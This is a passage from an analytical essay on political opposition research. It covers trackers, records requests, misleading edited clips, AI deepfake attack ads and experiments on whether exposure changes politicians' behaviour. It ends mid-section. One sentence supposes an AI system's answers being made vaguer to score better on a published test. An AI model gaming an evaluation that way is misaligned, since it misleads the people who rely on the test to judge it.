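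Property owners can also keep trackers out, even when recording would otherwise be legal. In 2017 an American Bridge tracker entered a private country club in Pennsylvania without permission so he could record a speech by Scott Wagner, a Republican state senator running for governor. Wagner grabbed the tracker's camera equipment and knocked away the phone he was holding. The state attorney general's office declined to prosecute either man. Candidates can avoid being filmed by speaking at private venues, and AI companies can similarly restrict who tests their models.

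Public-records requests let researchers obtain documents without approaching the candidate. In July 2018 America Rising used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, to request the dates, salaries, job title and position description for Abigail Spanberger's government employment. Spanberger, a Democratic candidate for the House in Virginia, had been a postal inspector before she joined the CIA. The National Archives forwarded the request to the Postal Service, which sent back her entire unredacted personnel folder, including her security clearance application. Such forms contain much sensitive personal information. America Rising passed the file to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PAC for House races.

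Spanberger accused Republicans of using her private information as a campaign tactic. In December 2018 the Postal Service's inspector general found that a human resources assistant had mishandled the request and that the release broke federal law and postal policy. The inspector general cleared America Rising because it had made the request through the proper channels. That is fair as to how the company got the form, since it had asked for much less than it received. But the company could have seen that the folder went well beyond its request, so the finding is a weaker defence of its decision to pass the form on.

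A records request can also put pressure on people even when it is clearly legal. In 2017 a lawyer working for America Rising requested the emails of several Environmental Protection Agency employees, each days after the employee had criticised the agency's direction or its head, Scott Pruitt. Some employees saw the requests as a threat to their freedom of speech.

### Who gets watched

American Bridge's Democratic donors and America Rising's Republican clients want material they can use against an opponent. They have little reason to pay for a report showing that the opponent has been consistent for ten years. Researchers at either organisation may find such evidence, but nobody is paying them to publish it.

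Funders also favor close races. American Bridge said that the candidates in its first batch of Research Books were "central to the fight for control" in 2026. Newsday (2026) reported that the group chose Senate races in Alaska, Iowa, Michigan and Mississippi for its June advertising campaign and passed over Maine, North Carolina and Texas because it did not expect those three races to lack resources. Focusing on close races makes sense for a group trying to win seats, but it is a poor way to find every politician who tells different audiences different things. Democrats have much less reason to pay for research on the 380 House seats outside the DCCC's 55 target races.

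Tracking groups make exceptions for people who matter beyond their own district. In 2014 American Bridge was following nearly every prominent Republican, including possible presidential candidates such as Marco Rubio and Scott Walker. America Rising's nonprofit arm later sent trackers after the writer Bill McKibben and the American Bridge donor Tom Steyer, two environmental advocates who were not running for office at the time. Its director said the two men had aggressively targeted conservative leaders.

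## How reliable is evidence gathered by an opponent?

A voter who sees a tracker's clip can usually guess that whoever chose it wants the candidate to lose. That is a reason to be careful with the clip but not much of a reason to ignore it, because voters can watch the candidate speak instead of relying on the tracker's word. Unlike an anonymous rumour, the clip can also be checked. Reporters can look for other footage of the same event or ask the tracker's employer for the rest of the recording.

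Mistakes are also likely to be exposed. The candidate usually knows what happened and has a strong reason to rebut a false accusation. Reporters who repeat the accusation have to correct it, and they will probably be warier of the group's next email. American Bridge and America Rising have relied on reporters to use their material year after year, so in theory frequent mistakes would seriously hurt either group.

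### John Geer's defence of attack advertising

John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, made the best-known academic case for attacks in *In Defense of Negativity* (2006). He studied presidential campaign advertising from 1960 to 2004 and counted any criticism of an opponent as negative. According to Vanderbilt University's *Negative ads play crucial role in political campaigns, says Vanderbilt professor* (2006), his main findings were that negative appeals dealt with issues more than positive ones did, and that candidates were more likely to offer evidence for their attacks than for their claims about themselves.

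Geer's explanation is that attackers look for criticisms they can document because they need viewers to believe them. One of his examples is a 2004 advertisement that showed John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, on a windsurfer and presented him as a man who kept changing direction. Geer argued that opponents have "every incentive" to raise such doubts, since the information matters to voters and the attacker can back it up. Kyle Mattes and David Redlawsk, the pollster who had commented on Chris Christie's silence, later took a similar view. According to The Washington Times (2015), their book argued that attacks give voters information they would not otherwise get, though the value depends on what the attack says.

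The main criticism is that an attack can mislead even when it comes with evidence. For example, an advertiser can cite a real vote but give viewers a false idea of what it was about. In an essay defending negativity, Geer (2008) conceded that many negative ads "unfairly, even scurrilously, isolate candidates' votes or statements", although he did not blame negativity for the wider problems of American politics.

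His definition makes the finding harder to apply here. *Rethinking the Concept of Negativity* points out that researchers generally count any criticism as negative, while many citizens use the word for criticism they think is unfair. Attacks could therefore be well documented on average even if the unfair ones, which people complain about, were not. The finding also compares attacks with candidates' praise of themselves, which is a low standard.

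Geer's data also end six years before the first super PACs. Pure attack ads made up 63% of presidential advertising in 2012 and 55% in 2016, the two highest shares on record. His results are decent evidence that attackers bother to find sources, but little evidence of how fairly a group like American Bridge uses them.

### David Perdue and the insulin pump

In October 2014 an American Bridge tracker filmed David Perdue, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, at a rally in Jonesboro. Perdue leaned down to sign something at a girl's hip and joked, "No pictures on this," while people nearby tried to block the camera. Brad Woodhouse, then American Bridge's president, emailed the clip under the headline "Watch a Republican Senate Candidate Sign a Young Woman's Torso," according to The Week, and BuzzFeed ran the story.

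Perdue had in fact signed an insulin pump, a device that diabetics wear. The girl, whom Perdue described as 13, had asked him and other prominent people to sign it to raise awareness of juvenile diabetes. The Hill's *Controversy, confusion after Perdue signs insulin pump* reported that BuzzFeed corrected its story after a second video, from a different angle, showed her holding something for him to sign. Her family also sent BuzzFeed a statement and a picture. The Week called the correction a retraction, but BuzzFeed rewrote the article instead of withdrawing it. In the corrected version, *Dems Miss Insulin Pump In Video Of Perdue Signing Young Woman*, BuzzFeed News admits that the original claim was inaccurate.

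American Bridge apologised on Twitter for the confusion but said it had posted the video "without commentary", according to The Hill's *Perdue ‘disappointed’ by insulin pump controversy*. That may be true of the video itself, but Woodhouse's headline was commentary, and the headline was the false part. Perdue also rejected the explanation, saying "No, it was no misunderstanding," and went on to use the girl's medical costs to attack Obamacare.

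The footage was unaltered, but the tracker didn't have a clear view of what Perdue signed, and American Bridge made a damaging guess. In this case, the clip alone was not enough to check the accusation. Reporters needed to see the other camera's footage or call the campaign before publishing.

The correction was at least fast. The rally was on a Thursday, and by Friday evening Perdue was answering questions about the mistake. It is harder to find evidence that the episode did American Bridge much harm. The group was embarrassed for a couple of days, but its fundraising grew in the following years, and in 2020 it was advertising against Perdue again.

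Alan Huffman, a veteran opposition researcher and author of a book on the subject, told The Week that the volume of the two groups' work "may make it harder to vet the underlying facts". He said that opposition research used to be "a painstaking and dirty job" but was now typically quick. A group that wants its clip in the same day's news has little time to call someone to check the facts.

### Hillary Clinton and the end of the line

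America Rising had a similar failure the next year. On 22 May 2015 its tracker filmed Hillary Clinton, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, leaving a small business forum at a brewery in Hampton, New Hampshire. On 1 June the group posted seven seconds of the footage on Vine, a service for short looping videos. A woman asks Clinton to sign something, and Clinton tells her to go to the end of the line. Colin Reed, America Rising's executive director, suggested that voters might get more attention from Clinton if they wrote a six-figure check to the Clinton Foundation.

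Guy Benson, a conservative commentator at Townhall and Fox News, wondered about the clip's context, and America Rising emailed him the full 17-minute recording. He found that Clinton had been shaking hands along a row of supporters and had apparently decided to sign things once she reached the end. She then spent about four minutes signing for everyone. Benson wrote that the short clip "isn't representative of her attitude or actions". Business Insider's *This is the awkward experience Hillary Clinton faces* (2015) found nothing "remotely nefarious" in the same footage.

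Harrington (2015) collected Benson's review and the hostile coverage for Media Matters in *Right-Wing Media Scandalize Deceptively Edited Anti-Clinton Clip From Republican PAC*. David Brock founded both Media Matters and American Bridge, so one side's researchers were checking the other side's work. The criticism still holds up because it rests on what Benson, a conservative, saw in America Rising's own recording.

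This case supports the argument for opponents' evidence better than Perdue's does. The tracker had filmed the whole scene, the group handed over the footage when asked, and the correction came from its own side. *Fox's Gutfeld Calls out Conservative PAC for Misleading Hillary Video* (McMurry, 2015) reported that the Fox host Greg Gutfeld criticised America Rising on air, saying, "When companies do stuff like that, we no longer trust you." A conservative group probably minds criticism on Fox more than a complaint from Media Matters.

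But the short version had already spread. Fox News' *Clinton to autograph seeker* left out the wider scene and called the clip "ready fodder" for other candidates. An aide to Martin O'Malley, one of Clinton's Democratic rivals, quickly posted a photograph of O'Malley signing an autograph for a little girl. By July the clip had looped more than eight million times, according to the Washington Free Beacon (2015). Vine replayed its videos automatically, so the number of viewers was much smaller, but surely larger than the number who watched 17 minutes of Clinton shaking hands.

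### Real votes and misleading advertisements

FactCheck.org, a nonpartisan project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, has examined several American Bridge advertisements. In one that ran in Georgia in December 2020, when Perdue was defending his seat in a runoff, a former Marine drill instructor says that Perdue votes for "pay raises for himself while he votes against military pay raises". *Cherry-Picked Pay-Raise Attacks on Perdue* (2020) traced the votes behind the claim.

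A 1989 law raises the pay of members of Congress automatically each year unless they pass legislation to stop it. Since 2009 they have always stopped it, usually with a short section in a huge spending bill. A senator who votes against the bill for any reason therefore also votes against the pay freeze. In March 2018 Perdue voted against a $1.3 trillion bill that contained such a freeze and also funded a 2.4% military pay rise. American Bridge cited this vote as evidence for both halves of its accusation, and cited one other vote for each half.

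Perdue said at the time that he objected to the cost and to how Congress had put the bill together. He had voted for other bills that froze congressional pay, and for legislation that gave the military a 3.1% rise. Zach Hudson, a spokesman for American Bridge, replied that "nothing in that statement is untrue" and added, "It doesn't matter what else he has voted on."

Hudson's defence works only if the claim is about single votes. Viewers probably understood it as a claim about what Perdue wanted, and his other votes are important evidence of that. Hudson's method would let a researcher accuse any senator who opposes large spending bills of opposing almost anything in them.

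Another American Bridge advertisement, from April 2020, said that Donald Trump had shipped China 17 tons of "our masks and supplies" early in the coronavirus pandemic. Planes chartered by the State Department did carry nearly 18 tons of equipment there in February, but the word "our" was misleading. *FactChecking Ad About Donating 'Our Masks and Supplies' to China* (2020) found that none of the equipment came from the government's reserves. Companies and charities, including Boeing and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, had donated it specifically for Chinese health workers. American Bridge's spokesman said the facts were "not up for debate", which was true of the weight and the planes.

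Other political groups do the same with video. In a December 2015 video, the Democratic super PAC Priorities USA Action paired Marco Rubio, then a Republican presidential candidate, with Trump, who wanted to deport every immigrant without legal permission to stay. The video showed Rubio saying "we are going to have to deport some people". *Deportation disinformation from Democratic super PAC*, a FactCheck.org article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a line the video left out from the same interview: "I do not believe you can round up and deport 11 million people."

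In 2020 Trump's campaign posted a clip in which Joe Biden seemed to ask himself why he was running. PolitiFact found that he was quoting Pope Francis. Both presidential campaigns were still publishing misleading edits in 2024. CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found that a Trump advertisement had cut important words from a remark by Kamala Harris about taxes and had also shortened a newspaper quotation (*New Trump attack ad deceptively edits out key words*). He also found that Harris's rapid-response account had repeatedly posted misleading clips and captions (*Harris campaign social media account has repeatedly deceived with misleading edits*).

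### The dispute over Wikipedia

BuzzFeed News' *GOP Opposition Research Firm Is Editing Democratic Politicians' Wikipedia Pages* (September 2014) reported that an America Rising researcher had written thousands of words on Wikipedia, almost all on Democratic politicians' pages. He used the name Sprinkler Court and disclosed his employer each time. Some edits were harmless, like one that corrected a Democratic senator's army rank. Others added unflattering material, such as the video of Bruce Braley, the Democratic Senate candidate in Iowa, disparaging the state's Republican senator, Chuck Grassley.

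Jonathan Hochman, a volunteer Wikipedia administrator, blocked the researcher's account in October. Tim Miller of America Rising said the firm would appeal. He argued in The Hill's *GOP firm plans appeal after researcher is blocked by Wikipedia* that nobody had pointed to a disruptive edit and that all the edits were accurate and relevant. Hochman told Morrongiello (2014), in *Should a Republican Be Allowed to Edit a Democrat’s Wikipedia Page?*, that the researcher may have been careful and factual but was still "the wrong person to be making that edit".

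Other administrators thought Hochman had gone too far. Kevin Gorman wrote that Wikipedia forbade paid editing only when the editor hid it, and that Sprinkler Court had followed the disclosure rules. He was also uneasy that the administrator who imposed the block ran a marketing firm. Hochman had given money to the Democratic National Committee in the past, though he called his decision completely nonpartisan. (The Week later wrote that America Rising was banned from the site, which overstates a disputed block on one employee's account.)

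Miller and Hochman were judging different things. Miller defended the edits one at a time, and on that basis he seems to have been right. But adding only damaging facts to the pages of one party's candidates makes those pages less balanced, even if the facts are true and well cited. Disclosure lets other editors know whose work to check, but they still have to find the favourable facts that an America Rising employee had no reason to look for.

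### AI-generated video

Campaigns can now make videos of things politicians said off camera. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeating "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said this to the news site Punchbowl News in an interview about his party's strategy. The video carried a small label disclosing the use of AI.

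A fact-checker would find that the quotation was real, but the committee had invented the voice, expression and repetition, and people judge a speaker's attitude largely from these. Schumer's sentence could mean that his party's argument was gaining support or that he was enjoying the shutdown. Someone reading the quotation can use the surrounding sentences to decide which he meant, whereas an attacker can animate Schumer so that he appears to be enjoying the shutdown.

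By June 2026 campaigns were using AI almost exclusively in attack ads, according to Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*. The most prominent example was a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, paid six figures for a campaign that showed him singing in a dress. Viewers can probably recognise that as a stunt more easily than they can spot a fake interview. In late October, PBS News' *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads* (2026) said the attacks were getting "more personal and more artificial".

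Generated video weakens the best argument for an opponent's evidence. Benson could ask America Rising for the other 17 minutes because a camera had recorded them, but a generated video has at most a transcript behind it. Convincing fakes also make it easier for a candidate to dismiss a genuine recording, so a tracking group needs the original file, with its date and place, and preferably someone else's footage of the same event.

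### Finding a fault and measuring it

Even if every clip is genuine and fairly captioned, a viewer still has to decide how much to infer from it about the candidate. Suppose two speakers each make 1,000 statements. The first contradicts himself in 1% of them and the second in 10%. An opponent searches both records and publishes five contradictions from each. Someone else checks 200 randomly chosen statements from each.

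| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contradictory statements | 10 | 100 |
| Contradictions the opponent publishes | 5 | 5 |
| Expected number in a random 200 | 2 | 20 |

The two speakers look alike in the opponent's clips. Five contradictions in 1,000 statements prove that each man's rate is at least 0.5%, but set almost no upper limit on it. The random samples separate the two easily. About 97% of the time, a sample of the first speaker's statements would contain four or fewer contradictions, and a sample of the second's would contain between 12 and 28.

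Random checking can miss a speaker's contradictions entirely. About 11% of the time, the sample from the first speaker would contain none, and a careless checker might call him perfectly consistent. The opponent, who read everything, would have found them. The clips might also differ in quality, since someone with 100 contradictions to choose from can pick worse ones than someone with ten, but viewers can't tell from a bad clip how often the speaker contradicts himself.

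Evidence gathered by an opponent can therefore show that a fault exists without showing how common it is. Sometimes that is enough, as when one recording refutes a candidate who says "I never said that." But five clips from an unknown number of speeches can't establish that a candidate habitually tells every audience what it wants to hear. Viewers would also need to know how many statements the opponent checked and what it left out, which is a matter for publication rules.

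Nonpartisan checkers also choose what to publish. By mid-October, the scorecard on PolitiFact's *2026 Midterms* (2026) showed 68 of 96 claims, or 71%, rated mostly false or worse. That doesn't mean 71% of everything candidates said was false, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that sound doubtful and seldom check ones that are obviously true.

The same limit applies to the evidence against the tracking groups. The insulin pump, the autograph line and the two American Bridge advertisements are failures that somebody noticed and chose to write about. These cases show that both groups have misled people, but not how often or which group is worse. Fact-checkers also have more to examine under American Bridge's own name, because it buys so much advertising. America Rising's company sells research to clients, who publish it under their own names.

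## Does exposure change votes or candidates' behaviour?

Tracking groups publish clips to make candidates lose votes. The threat of a clip might also make candidates more careful about what they say, which would benefit even voters who never see one. Both effects are harder to demonstrate than they look from the famous cases. The best evidence on behaviour comes from experiments with fact-checkers and a newspaper, not from trackers.

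### George Allen in 2006

In August 2006 George Allen, a Republican senator from Virginia, was running for re-election and looked like a strong candidate for president in 2008. S. R. Sidarth, an Indian-American university student, had spent five days filming him for his Democratic opponent, Jim Webb. At a rally on 11 August, Allen pointed Sidarth out, called him "Macaca", an obscure racial slur, and told the crowd to "welcome Macaca to America". Webb won in November by 49.6% to 49.2%, or about 9,000 votes. Commentators have called damaging clips "Macaca moments" ever since.

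In *Macaca Moments Reconsidered* (2010), the political scientist David Karpf argued that the clip itself had a fairly small effect, contrary to the usual account that YouTube turned a local remark into a national scandal and cost Allen his seat. Webb's campaign was unsure what to do with the video and kept it for three days. Before uploading it on 14 August, the campaign persuaded The Washington Post to run a front-page story, which came out at about the same time as the clip. The Post had its own reasons to be interested, because Allen might run for president and The New Republic had published an article about his racial history that April. The clip got more than 380,000 views, but most of the viewers probably lived outside Virginia.

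Karpf gives more of the credit to organised supporters. He coded 825 posts about the race on DailyKos, then the largest progressive blogging community in the country, from December 2005 to the day before the election. Activists there and on a Virginia blog had urged Webb to run, and their effort raised only $40,000 but found 240 volunteers. The DailyKos community later gave Webb $193,248, and his campaign and other online groups raised another $700,000 through the same donation service.

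The activist bloggers also shaped which part of Allen's remark got attention. Webb's campaign at first stressed the reference to "the real world of Virginia", hoping to appeal to affluent Democrats in northern Virginia. The bloggers concentrated on the slur and returned to it for two and a half months. They wrote 14 posts about the race in the first half of August and 164 in the second half, and kept writing as Allen made further mistakes, including a testy answer to a debate question about his mother's Jewish upbringing. Only 6.9% of the posts used a YouTube video.

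Webb was about ten points behind in the polls before the remark and about five points behind afterwards. That is a big change if the remark caused it, but Webb still had to make up the other five points in the following weeks. Karpf's posts are good evidence of what activists did, but they don't measure what changed voters' minds. The result was also close enough that any of several things could have decided it. If about 4,500 Webb voters had chosen Allen, the race would have been roughly tied, so Webb might have lost if either the clip or the volunteers had been missing.

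Karpf compared Allen with Michele Bachmann, who was running for re-election to the House in Minnesota in 2008. On 17 October, Bachmann suggested on the television programme Hardball that the news media should investigate whether members of Congress were "pro-America or anti-America". The clip of her remarks got about 189,000 views, and her opponent, Elwyn Tinklenberg, raised more than $810,000 online in 48 hours, nearly as much as in the previous nine months. Interest on DailyKos faded within about a week, and Bachmann won 46% to 43%.

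The comparison fits Karpf's theory that a clip needs a lasting organisation behind it, but the races differed in other ways too. Allen made his remark in August, so Webb had almost three months to use it, while Tinklenberg had less than three weeks to spend his money. Allen's seat could decide which party controlled the Senate, while Bachmann's attracted little attention in a presidential year. With two cases and at least three differences, nobody can tell which difference mattered. Karpf says his design can't establish cause. He also picked two remarks that journalists had already made famous, so we can learn little from his study about clips that failed to spread.

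### Todd Akin in 2012

Todd Akin made his remark about "legitimate rape" in a television interview with Charles Jaco of KTVI in St. Louis, broadcast on 19 August 2012, according to St. Louis Beacon's *Akin's comments about 'legitimate rape' attract more national attention* (2012). The remark is often listed as the trackers' greatest success, and FactCheck.org's *American Bridge 21st Century* wrongly credits one of the group's trackers with recording it. American Bridge's contribution was to have somebody watching local television. That was still useful, because Jaco went straight on to a question about the economy. He told CJR's *Backstory* (2012) that his colleagues had missed the remark too.

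TheBlaze (2012), quoting the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, reported that a tracker from the Missouri Democratic Party had openly followed Akin for more than a year. His campaign's website included her in a photograph of women who supposedly supported him.

By the next day, the Republican group Crossroads GPS had cancelled its advertising in Missouri, where it had already spent more than $4 million against Akin's opponent, Senator Claire McCaskill. The party's Senate campaign committee also cut him off, according to St. Louis Beacon's *The chiefs vs. the base* (2012). But St. Louis Public Radio (2012) reported that, after an initial dip, Akin was again about level with McCaskill in the polls within two weeks. American Bridge later mailed Missouri voters a card that played the remark aloud when opened, according to Talking Points Memo's *American Bridge Sends Talking Mailer Of Todd Akin’s ‘Legitimate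 Rape’ Comment*.

McCaskill won by nearly 55% to 39%. KBIA (2012), a Missouri radio station, described an exit poll in which nearly two-thirds of voters said they had considered the remark, and those voters overwhelmingly chose McCaskill. The poll exaggerates the remark's effect, since many of those voters were presumably Democrats who would have voted for her anyway. The Associated Press (2012) also pointed to her considerable cash advantage and her long effort to present her opponent as extreme. But Akin's 16-point defeat is hard to explain without the remark, which also cost him much of the money he needed to recover.

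Akin's case is poor evidence that exposing inconsistency hurts a candidate, because his position was consistent. He opposed abortion in cases of rape both before and after the interview. Voters and donors punished him for his false claim about pregnancy and his offensive wording.

### What attacks do on average

Famous cases are poor evidence of an attack's usual effect, because people remember the ones that seemed to work. In *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007), Lau, Sigelman and Rovner tried to collect every study of those effects, published or not. They found 111, with 294 relevant results. These included laboratory experiments, surveys and analyses of real election returns, and each study compared more negative advertisements or campaigns with less negative ones.

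To combine such different studies, the researchers converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ on the outcome. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small. They then gave larger studies more weight and corrected for imprecise survey questions. These are some of the averages, with the signs arranged so that a minus means a decrease:

| Effect of a more negative campaign on | Results | Average effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
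|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the advertisement | 21 | +0.35 | Yes |
| Knowledge about the campaign | 15 | +0.07 | Yes |
| Liking for the target | 31 | −0.14 | Yes, barely |
| Liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.21 | Yes |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.02 | No |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.04 | No |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | Yes |

Attacks made people like the target a little less, but they also made people like the attacker less. The average effect on votes was close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the attacker's party made a difference, or that challengers gained more from attacking than incumbents did.

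This helps to explain why campaign professionals are so sure that attacks work. Richard Romero, a former Democratic leader of the New Mexico State Senate, said that while a negative advertisement runs "you can see your opponent's favorable polling numbers degrade". He was probably right, but an attack can also lower the attacker's own numbers. The researchers cite a Republican advertisement in New Jersey's 2005 race for governor that used criticism of the Democratic candidate by his ex-wife. It backfired, and a close race became a comfortable Democratic win.

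An average of zero is consistent with some attacks gaining votes and others losing them. A super PAC might also spare its candidate some of the backlash, because viewers may blame the group instead, but the averages don't show whether this happens. They also leave out news reports of wrongdoing by politicians, so they don't measure the effect of a scandal, and the researchers did not separate attacks that documented a contradiction from other attacks. The results therefore don't show that a good clip is useless, but they do count strongly against assuming that a group has changed an election because it has published a lot of damaging material.

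Voters also judge such material partly by whom it hurts. *Politicians' misinformation, its correction and partisanship in Italy* reports survey experiments in which people read false statements by politicians and then corrections. The corrections generally reduced agreement with the false statements, but people who liked the politician were more likely to resist the correction. A tracking group may therefore have the least effect on the supporters its target most needs to keep, though in a race as close as Allen's it might not need to persuade them.

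### Warning state legislators about fact-checkers

Even if most clips change few votes, candidates may fear them because they cannot know in advance which remark will ruin them. A small risk of losing office could be enough to make them check their facts. Rick Wilson, a Republican media consultant, said that campaigns had less and less latitude for nonsense in advertisements because nobody wanted to spend three days under attack from PolitiFact. Some campaigns deny that they care. In 2012 a presidential candidate's pollster said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers."

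Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this with 1,169 state legislators before the November 2012 election. The legislators served in nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of almost equal size:

- One group got letters explaining that PolitiFact was working in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. The letters included two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire", one for each party.
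- The second group got letters saying only that the researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. This was to find out whether legislators would behave differently merely because they knew about the study.
- The third group got nothing.

The researchers sent the letters three times, in August, September and October. They counted the legislators who got a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse, or had their factual claims questioned in a news article or blog post. Five of the legislators who got the warning (1.3%) met either criterion, compared with 22 (2.8%) in the other two groups combined. The second group did not differ significantly from the third, which suggests that the threat in the letters mattered more than knowing about a study.

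The risk fell by more than half, but the numbers are very small. If the letters had done nothing, about 9 of the 27 criticised legislators would have been in the warned group, so the result depends on roughly four people. The main statistical test gave a p-value of 0.028, meaning that if the letters had no effect, chance would produce a reduction at least this large about 3% of the time. This was a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the letters making things worse, would have given about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but the experiment needs repeating with more cases.

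State legislators were also a favourable group to test, because one bad story can make up much of their coverage, as Pat Dennis said of small races. A senator with a press office and millions of dollars for advertising might care much less about a letter. But some legislators probably never read their letters, so the effect on those who did would be larger than the average effect.

The result could also mean that the warned legislators said less. Nyhan and Reifler checked for this by counting PolitiFact ratings of any kind, news articles about each legislator and pages on the legislators' websites, and found no significant difference in any of them. But a politician can give just as many speeches and make fewer factual claims in them. The researchers acknowledged this possibility in a footnote and said that testing it would require coding the legislators' actual statements.

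### Fewer false statements in Italy

In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) studied politicians' actual statements with Pagella Politica, a leading Italian fact-checking organisation, and found that fact-checking discouraged politicians from making false claims. The economist Sergei Guriev (2023) described the experiment in slides about an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Fact-Checking Politicians*. The experiment covered 55 mid-level politicians on Twitter for sixteen weeks. Pagella Politica publicly announced that statements by ten of them were false and then promoted the announcements, while the other 45 served as a comparison group. The researchers measured how each group's statements changed.

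In one earlier version, Mattozzi and colleagues estimated that the number of incorrect statements fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In another, they reported that politicians tended to replace incorrect statements with silence or with statements nobody could verify, and did not make more correct statements.

Ten politicians is a small sample, and Italian politicians on Twitter may not behave like American candidates at town halls. But the finding addresses the question the American experiment left open. A politician who stops giving a false unemployment figure improves the debate slightly, even if he says nothing instead. If he switches to promising "a stronger economy for everyone", the fact-checker has one fewer false statement to report, but voters still don't know his view of unemployment.

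### Publicity in Vietnam

Exposure can also discourage useful speech. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, ran an experiment in the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state. Delegates can question ministers in public, which sometimes embarrasses the government. In one session, a delegate asked the information minister about phone companies that overcharged customers. The minister at first failed to answer and, when asked again, admitted he had no information.

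Transcripts of these sessions were already public, but they ran to hundreds of pages, and few voters could have found their delegate in them. In 2010 the researchers and VietnamNet, a major online newspaper, made individual web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates. Each page had the delegate's speeches and questions, with a scorecard that counted critical questions and compared the delegate with others. VietnamNet delivered a letter to each delegate to make sure they knew about their page, and offered each an interview, which only 59 accepted.

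On average, the pages had no detectable effect on what delegates did. The researchers then compared provinces by internet subscription rate, expecting the pages to matter more where more people could read them. Where subscriptions reached about 8%, the level in Vietnam's two main cities, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions than the comparison group and criticised ministers over 12% less. They were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Party officials had been less likely to renominate them or had put them in harder districts, and the researchers found no sign that voters had turned against them.

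The result for the best-connected provinces is less certain than the overall result. City delegates may differ from rural ones in many ways besides their constituents' internet access, and the researchers called these later findings "more speculative". *Sunshine works*, Anderson's World Bank comment on the study, defended publicity. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot analysis from Uganda, which holds competitive elections. It found that members of parliament with public scorecards were 50% more likely to participate in later sessions.

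These results are compatible if people under scrutiny try to please whoever can punish them. Ugandan members had to face voters, whereas Vietnamese delegates depended largely on the party. American candidates face real elections, but they also depend on donors, party committees and primary voters, as Akin found within a day of his interview. A tracker may therefore push a candidate in a safe seat towards saying what primary voters want to hear. This would make the candidate more consistent, but not necessarily more honest or more useful to everyone else in the district.

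### How candidates protect themselves

Parties responded to the Allen case by warning their candidates. In its guidebook for 2008, the National Republican Senatorial Committee told candidates to assume they were always on camera, according to Karpf. It also recommended that they film their opponents.

The easiest precaution is to say less. When Chris Christie said "Who knows?" about the contraception ruling, American Bridge had very little to use until he answered the question in Iowa. Candidates can also repeat a few prepared lines at every stop. This consistency protects voters from hearing different promises in different towns, but anyone watching learns almost nothing about how the candidates would handle a question they had not prepared for.

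Other candidates try to avoid being filmed by restricting access to their events or speaking at private venues. In 2024 the campaign of Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, admitted using anti-recording technology against trackers. The equipment emitted ultrasound, which people cannot hear but can interfere with microphones. The audience could still hear Moreno, but a tracker would have trouble proving to voters outside the room what he had said.

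In 2021, New Jersey's Democratic governor, Phil Murphy, sent a tracker to the town halls of his Republican challenger, Jack Ciattarelli. Ciattarelli often acknowledged the man, sometimes introduced him by name and joked that his presence was a symbol of transparency. This probably made Ciattarelli look confident, and it avoided the kind of hostility that had destroyed Allen's presidential hopes. It also reminded everyone in the room, including Ciattarelli, that Murphy's campaign was listening, so he may still not have spoken freely.

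### Consistency or concealment?

A tracking group can't easily tell whether it has made a candidate more consistent or has only led her to avoid speaking in public. Imagine a senator who makes 200 checkable statements a year, 20 of which contradict something she has said elsewhere. After a tracker starts following her, she begins looking up her old positions before she speaks. She still makes 200 statements, but only 10 are contradictory. Now suppose she instead speaks half as often in public and changes nothing else. She makes 100 statements, and 10 are contradictory. The tracker finds half as many contradictions in both cases, but her rate falls from 10% to 5% in the first, while in the second it stays at 10% and voters hear 100 fewer statements.

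A researcher could tell these two cases apart by counting what she says in public, but that count would not identify a third case, in which she moves her contradictions to private events. Trackers followed Mitt Romney throughout the 2012 campaign, for example, but his remark about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax came at a private fundraiser, where somebody secretly recorded it. A researcher who had only his public speeches would have missed it.

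The evidence that exposure leads to concealment is somewhat better than the evidence that it leads to consistency. The Italian politicians made fewer false statements but no more true ones, and some of the Vietnamese delegates asked fewer questions. Moreno's equipment could only have helped to hide what he said. The American legislators may have become more accurate, but nobody checked whether they had also become vaguer. An AI company could likewise improve its results on a published test by making its system's answers vaguer. To rule out vagueness as the explanation, a checker would have to record how often the politician gave a clear answer as well as how often the answers conflicted.

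## Why might an opponent find more than a neutral investigator?

American Bridge opposed Mitt Romney, so it had a reason to compile 2,500 pages on him. An impartial researcher on a fixed salary might have stopped much sooner. Lawyers make a similar argument for the adversarial procedure of American and English courts, in which each side gathers evidence for its own case and a judge or jury decides between them. The main alternative is the inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, in which the judge takes an active part in the investigation. Economists have worked out when a decision-maker should expect better evidence from opponents than from a neutral investigator, and experimenters have tested parts of the theory on students.

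### Opponents who already know the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts considered parties who already have the relevant information and want to influence someone's decision. The parties can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

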